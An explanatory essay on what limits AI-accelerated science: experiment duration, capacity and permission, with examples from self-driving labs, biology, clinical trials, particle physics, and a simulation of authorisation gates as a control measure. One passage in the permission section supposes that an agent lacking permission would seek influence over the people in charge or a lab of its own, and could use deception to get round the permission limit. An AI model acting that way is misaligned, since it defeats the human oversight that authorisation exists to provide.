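In materials science, an agent has to make a physical sample and measure it. A self-driving laboratory does this with robots, and a program uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. *Infrastructure First* (2026) gives a human baseline of a few experiments per person per day, and rarely more than about ten reactions in organic chemistry. One automated laboratory made more than two target materials a day with little human help. Another produced up to 6,048 thin films a day.

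These rates say little about which laboratory is better, because a film can form in seconds while a ceramic powder may need hours in a furnace. They also combine duration and capacity:

experiments per day = experiments running at once / days each one takes

A laboratory that runs 100 experiments at once, each lasting ten days, finishes ten a day. A laboratory that runs one experiment at a time, each lasting 2.4 hours, also finishes ten a day. But in 30 days the faster laboratory can do 300 experiments in a row, using all the earlier results to choose each one, while the larger one can react to its results only twice. An agent looking for the temperature at which a seal fails would much prefer the faster laboratory. If it wanted to measure 300 known compounds, it would have no reason to prefer either.

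*The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes seven self-driving laboratories that Sargent and colleagues built. In one project, the team took two hours to test 30 catalysts for converting carbon dioxide into other chemicals. The program's model showed how each property of a catalyst affected its predictions, but scientists still edited those relationships by hand, using their knowledge of the chemistry. Carnegie Mellon University is building on a larger scale, with 60,000 square feet of shared laboratory space and more than 80 major instruments.

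In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent submit measurement jobs, interpret data from two kinds of chemical instrument, flag failed experiments and rank a set of oxidants, all within limits that people had set beforehand. Liu and colleagues argue that for a laboratory to be autonomous, its agent must not only analyze data well but also be trustworthy enough to operate equipment unsupervised and defer to a person when appropriate.

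The need for permission limits AI more in laboratories than in mathematics, partly because laboratory work requires more trust. A mistake in a proof wastes some computing time, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command in a laboratory can damage equipment, use up scarce materials or put people in danger.

Robots can also miss things that nobody programmed them to look for. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques on a project that kept failing. After six months, the team found that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with the reaction. Rodriques expects people to stay heavily involved until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily film that should not be there.

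The best-known dispute over an automated laboratory is about what A-Lab made. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is the source of the rate of two materials a day, and its team described its results in *Nature* in 2023. A program identified the products from their X-ray patterns. In 2024 Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues argued that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that some of the patterns fitted poorly, and that many products were probably known compounds with their atoms arranged less regularly than the program assumed. *Nature* later published a correction. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that A-Lab made target compounds by the corrected criteria, but that nobody should treat the work as a settled discovery of 43 new materials.

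The robots made samples faster than anyone could reliably identify them. An agent that wants facts learns little from a sample until it knows what the sample is. More furnaces would only add to the backlog of unidentified samples, so the agent would gain more from a better X-ray instrument or an expert's time.

### Living cells, patients and particles

Biologists still have to run many experiments because they can't reliably predict the results. In McCarty's example, nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a gene from a small cress plant will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week.

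Much of that time is spent waiting for cells to grow. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, so a single cell can become a billion in ten hours. Human cells divide about once a day and would take a month. Faster-growing organisms can reduce some of these delays. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt marsh bacterium, doubles every 9.4 minutes and would reach a billion in under five hours. A scientist who found a way to use it instead of *E. coli* would shorten many experiments.

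The price of materials limits how many experiments biologists can run. According to McCarty, one letter of DNA cost about $20 to make in 2000 and costs about $0.10 now, but the price has not fallen since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids takes 3,000 letters of DNA to encode, which cost about $300. An AI system might design 10,000 such proteins overnight, but the DNA to test them all would cost $3 million.

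Tests on whole animals and people take much longer. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, says in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that animal experiments can take months and human ones often take years, or decades when the outcome is long-term health. He blames some of the delay on bureaucracy, but much of it on having to test drugs that barely work. Covid vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

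A clinical trial needs fewer patients to detect the effect of a stronger drug. Suppose half of all patients with some cancer survive for five years on the existing treatment. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that raises this to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level. For a drug that raises survival to 90%, it needs about 17 per group.

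An AI that invented much more effective drugs could run far more trials with the same number of volunteers, because each trial would need fewer patients to show that the drug works. Measuring five-year survival would still take five years, unless an earlier sign, such as a scan, reliably predicted it. A trial with only 17 patients per group would also be very unlikely to reveal a side effect that harms one person in 1,000.

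In particle physics, the instrument takes many years to build, even though the experiment is almost instantaneous. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. In 1994, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the accelerator that would find it, and the machine first collided protons in 2009. Amodei writes that particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might not do much better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

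| Field | How long one experiment takes | What limits how many can run | Who may run them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Minutes to check a very long proof | Computers | Anyone |
| Machine learning | Minutes to months | Processors | Whoever the processors' owners choose |
| Materials science | Seconds to days | Robots, furnaces and measuring instruments | Whoever the laboratory trusts with its equipment |
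| Drug development | Days in cells, months in animals, years in people | Materials, animals and volunteers | Researchers with approval from regulators and ethics committees |
| Particle physics | A fraction of a second, after years of construction | A handful of large accelerators | Teams that win time on the machine |

### What money, robots and permission would change

More money mainly increases capacity by buying processors, DNA and furnaces, although it can't buy a second large accelerator this year. It can also shorten experiments indirectly by funding research into faster methods.

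Robots also increase capacity, and they save time by working through the night and moving samples without delay, but they cannot make a slow reaction finish sooner. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where people can standardise the samples, procedures and instruments, and less with expeditions, one-off observations and very large facilities.

Permission to run experiments removes the wait for approval and immediately increases capacity if suitable instruments are idle, but it doesn't make cells divide faster.

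Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated the effects of duration and permission separately. The simulated agents make discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time, and intelligence affects only which hypothesis they choose. An agent of intelligence β picks the most useful hypothesis available with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

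β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose one hypothesis in 100 is useful. An agent with β = 0.9 picks a useful one 90% of the time, and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 11% of the time. The first agent is therefore about eight times as fast, and it can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare useful hypotheses become.

Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to make every discovery it could when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 units when each test took one. Both totals equal the time for about nine tests.

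Luuk then made the agents wait for authorisation at ten of the 100 possible discoveries. When tests were quick, this cut the advantage of the β = 0.9 agent over the β = 0.1 agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The smarter agent wastes little time on useless tests, so a fixed wait for authorisation takes up a larger share of its time. Luuk concludes that people can control AI systems better by restricting their actions and knowledge than by limiting their intelligence. Where possible, designers should make important actions depend on slow physical steps.

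The simulation assumes that the length of a test is fixed. Luuk's agents cannot invent a quicker test, run several at once or find the answer in old data. The ninefold limit on the speedup also depends on the intelligence assigned to the weaker agent. If people choose hypotheses much worse than β = 0.1 implies, a superintelligent agent could be far more than nine times as fast.

Each limit would give an agent reason to seek different things. An agent short of capacity wants money and machines, much as in the usual argument about resources. If duration is the problem, it has reason to start experiments early, run many at once in case it needs the results, and look for faster methods. If it lacks permission, it needs the trust of the people in charge, some influence over them, or a laboratory of its own. An agent could use deception to get around only the permission limit, since deceiving people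 does not affect physical processes such as bacterial growth.

### How much faster science could go

Amodei proposes asking how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task, as economists ask about a little more labour or land. Five things can reduce the benefit: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. Amodei still predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, but strongly doubts it could fit 100 years into one.

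An AI might be able to speed up a project tenfold but not a hundredfold, because experiments take time. Suppose a project takes ten rounds, each with three months of thinking followed by a one-month experiment, or 40 months in all. An AI that thought instantly would finish in ten months. If it also chose its experiments well enough to need only four rounds, it would finish in four months, which is ten times as fast. To be 100 times as fast, it would have to finish in 12 days, but a single experiment takes a month.

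Amodei's optimism rests mainly on tools such as gene editing and better microscopes. Amodei guesses that biologists make about one major discovery of this kind a year, that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress, and that many could have come earlier. CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, is a good example. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that part of biology is limited by thought, because some of the facts needed for the next discovery are already in print.

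McCarty shares the hope but thinks biologists must first find ways to run experiments faster and collect better data. Many of them want a computer model of a whole cell so they can replace slow experiments with simulations. But to build one, they need measurements of real cells that nobody has taken yet. Even *E. coli* has hundreds of genes whose purpose is unknown.

DeBardeleben expects experiments to stay scarce when reasoning is plentiful. An obvious objection is that capable AI would also be better at deciding which experiments are worth doing. DeBardeleben accepts this, but answers that no model can use a measurement that nobody has made. That is true, but it doesn't settle how many new measurements a given problem needs.

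DeBardeleben cites some evidence that a system can run out of things to think about. Pal and colleagues ran a program for up to 2,000 rounds, in which it generated ideas and linked them in a network. It kept adding new concepts, but after a few hundred rounds they took it no further from its starting point. A stronger program might have gone further before it stalled.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related shortage, the "data wall", in which developers may run out of good text to train larger models. Genewein and colleagues think this could slow progress without stopping it, because developers can use computing power to produce more data, by running simulations or by having models improve on their own answers.

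This argument applies to the data that make a system capable, not to every fact the system might later need. A simulation can produce endless chess practice because programmers know the rules, but it can show how an untested drug affects the liver only if someone already understands the liver well enough to simulate it. Genewein and colleagues also write that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to wait for experimental results, especially from physical experiments, and that nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit. They suggest, however, that more capable systems may need fewer experiments.

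People who expect faster progress build on that last suggestion, arguing that a much better mind would need fewer experiments, design better ones and learn more from old data. In the example of the 40-month project, such a mind might need only one round and finish in a month. It might also replace the month-long experiment with a quicker one. Nobody has seen a superintelligence work, so there is little evidence to support a confident estimate of how many experiments it would need.

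Some evidence supports each part of this argument. CRISPR shows that old data can contain an overlooked discovery. In the simulated search for a hidden source, good experimental design roughly doubled the information from ten measurements, but a gain of that size would still leave most experiments necessary.

The laws of physics are short, but even a very powerful computer could not work out everything else from them, contrary to a bolder version of the argument. The laws describe how things change, not what exists to begin with, so someone who knew them perfectly would still have to find out what a dog is. Simulating a human body atom by atom would also take an impractical amount of computing.

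Amodei partly accepts these arguments but expects limits that are firm at first to loosen as AI finds ways around them, for example by inventing tests on cells that replace tests on animals. The disagreement is largely about how soon that would happen and how much delay would remain.

Both sides, including those who think experiments will stay scarce, can agree that mathematics and software will advance first, because these fields have the quickest and most decisive tests. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof, which was that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. Success in mathematics and software is weak evidence of how fast AI will advance in medicine.

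The two views make different predictions about laboratories. If more capable models need far fewer experiments, the number of experiments behind each discovery should fall steeply as models improve, and a small laboratory with an excellent model should be able to compete with a large one. If experiments remain the constraint, waiting lists for instruments should grow, and the best-equipped laboratories should pull ahead of others that use the same models. OpenAI's number of experiments per researcher is at a record high, so cheaper reasoning has not reduced the demand for experiments there so far. This doesn't settle the matter, because each discovery may take fewer experiments even while the total rises.
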